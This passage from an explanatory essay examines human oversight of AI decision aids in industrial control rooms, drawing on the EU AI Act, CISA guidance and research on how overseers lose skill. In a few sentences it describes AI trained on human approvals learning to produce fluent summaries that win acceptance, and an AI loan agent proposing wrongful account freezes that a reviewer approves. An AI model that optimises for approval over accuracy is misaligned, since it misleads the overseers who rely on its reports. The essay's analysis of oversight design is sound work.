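The amendment also weakened a training duty that was already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

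Whether a decision aid counts as high-risk depends partly on a new definition of "safety component". An AI system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience does not qualify. The supplier determines the intended purpose, and might describe an alarm-ranking program as a convenience. The program should still qualify under the failure criterion if hiding the wrong alarm could cause an accident.

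The experiments on commission errors are a good reason to reject one reply the supplier could make, that the program only gives advice and a trained operator would notice a mistake. If regulators accepted this, the program would escape the rules on oversight on the assumption that the oversight worked.

### Guidance for industrial plants

While the European duties are on hold, plants can use voluntary guidance such as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA published it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies represent seven countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

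The guidance warns that AI can raise false alarms that distract operators, and that operators who depend on AI may miss critical information when the AI misses it. It advises plants to learn how often an AI system gives false alarms and compare this with how often real faults occur. It also recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A separate vibration sensor can expose an error that the AI's own explanation would repeat, so this advice is more useful than a general instruction to be careful.

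CISA encourages companies to use models whose decisions people can understand, but calls it "an open question" whether current explainable AI techniques are adequate for industrial control. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also tells companies to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they buy AI, which for many plants would mean fixing the alarm system first.

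| What an operator needs | EU AI Act | CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Right to decide | Can disregard or override the output | Human involvement in critical actions |
| Information | Output the deployer can interpret, and stated limits | Explanations where possible, and independent sensors |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but warns that problems can escalate before people notice |
| Controls | A way to stop the AI | A return to conventional automation or manual control |
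| Skill | Competence and training | Training that maintains operating skills |

CISA's fallback is more practical than a stop button alone, because CISA specifies what should run the plant once the AI is off. The fallback depends on operators who can still run the plant by hand, and CISA lists the loss of that skill as a risk of using AI.

### Why leave the decision with the operator?

Operators often have information that the software lacks, such as that maintenance staff have isolated a pump or that a certain valve sticks in cold weather. The clinicians in the cancer and Covid-19 experiment likewise had to supply what was missing from the model. Some decisions also involve values that are not in the data. After a regional power cut, for example, someone has to choose which areas to reconnect first.

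Local knowledge does not help much if the operator has no time to connect it with the diagnosis, so it helps to collect some of it earlier. If the operator can mark pump B as isolated at the start of a shift, the decision aid can take this into account during an alarm flood. But nobody can enter every relevant fact in advance, so operators still need a way to reject advice that overlooks one.

Another argument is that someone has to answer for the decision. CISA writes that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but this statement doesn't specify which humans. The operator is the easiest to identify because the record shows who pressed the button.

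The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, this person absorbs the blame for a system failure they lacked the authority or information to prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who checks 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, and approves some wrongful account freezes. It argues that the company remains accountable and that the approvals show the oversight was badly designed. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, this reviewer would have 96 seconds per proposal, while an operator at the threshold of an alarm flood has 60 seconds per alarm.

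This objection is a good argument against companies blaming operators to avoid responsibility, but it does not show that operators should lose the right to decide. A company can give an operator authority and still accept responsibility for the alarm system, the decision aid and the staffing. Fear of blame could make oversight worse, because an operator who has an accident after rejecting correct advice cannot blame the computer, as one who followed wrong advice can. If managers use the log mainly to find someone to punish, operators can protect themselves by following the aid, even when another action would be safer for the plant.

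### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Plants also keep operators in charge so that someone can take over when the software fails. CISA says human oversight helps because it keeps people trained for emergencies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue instead that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who spend their time approving an AI's work lose the attention, judgement and skill they need to catch its mistakes.

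The disagreement is largely about what the overseer does. An operator who diagnoses faults before comparing answers with the aid regularly practises diagnosis, while one who only approves the aid's diagnoses practises only approval. Bainbridge's observations of process operators support Mitchell and colleagues on the second case. Mitchell and colleagues' own evidence is less direct, because theirs is a position paper and much of its recent evidence comes from people who write essays or code with AI. That evidence does not show how quickly a licensed plant operator with regular simulator training would lose skills.

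Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an AI agent takes a series of actions while the user tries to keep up. They make this point in answer to the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A decision aid that names one fault is closer to a search engine, so their concern applies most to software that also carries out procedures.

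Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help, but not that they would solve the problem, as others expect. People need attention and judgement to use an explanation, they argue, and no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat every approval as a success and train the AI on it, so that tired people who approve fluent summaries teach the AI to produce more of them. A company could make a similar mistake without retraining the AI if it judged a decision aid by how often operators accept its advice.

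Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, breaks, rotating tasks and removing targets that discourage careful checking. They also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether people catch them, though they acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. In a plant, these tests belong in a simulator, because a planted error in a live control room could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A few tests would be weak evidence about one operator, since someone who catches only 60% of wrong diagnoses still has a 22% chance of catching three out of three. Results for a whole crew would be more informative and harder to use against one person.

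### When the plant should shut itself down

If operators cannot reliably act in time, a plant can stop automatically, in line with HSE's advice after Milford Haven not to rest ultimate safety on a response to an alarm. The automatic trip does not have to replace the operator. It can wait until a reading reaches a dangerous limit, which leaves the operator free to act before then. Let $h$ be the chance that the operator fails to act in time, $q$ the chance that the trip fails when needed, and $H$ the cost of an accident. Let $n$ be the number of false trips for each real emergency and $T$ the cost of one false trip. If the trip and the operator fail independently, adding the trip pays when

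$$h\,(1-q)\,H > n\,T$$

Suppose an accident costs €50 million, a false trip costs €500,000 and the automatic trip fails in 1% of emergencies. If an overloaded operator fails in 30% of emergencies, the automatic trip is worthwhile with up to 29 false trips per real emergency. If an operator with plenty of time fails in only 2%, it is worthwhile with up to one. The case for automatic shutdown is therefore strongest where alarm floods make operators least reliable. When deaths are possible, $H$ is much larger and a plant should accept many more false trips.

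The calculation is invalid if one faulty sensor can affect both the operator's judgment and the trip. It also assumes that stopping is safe, but shutting down a grid is the disaster its operators are trying to prevent. Grids can automatically disconnect some customers to prevent a wider collapse, but people still have to restore the supply.

When events move too fast for anyone to judge each action, operators can still exercise authority beforehand. One grid expert told Svensson that automation makes it more important to decide on the input data for the calculations, instead of making most decisions close to the time of operation. Operators could also help set trip limits and decide which actions the software may take without approval. They would then have hours to apply their knowledge of the plant, and could test the settings in a simulator before an emergency.
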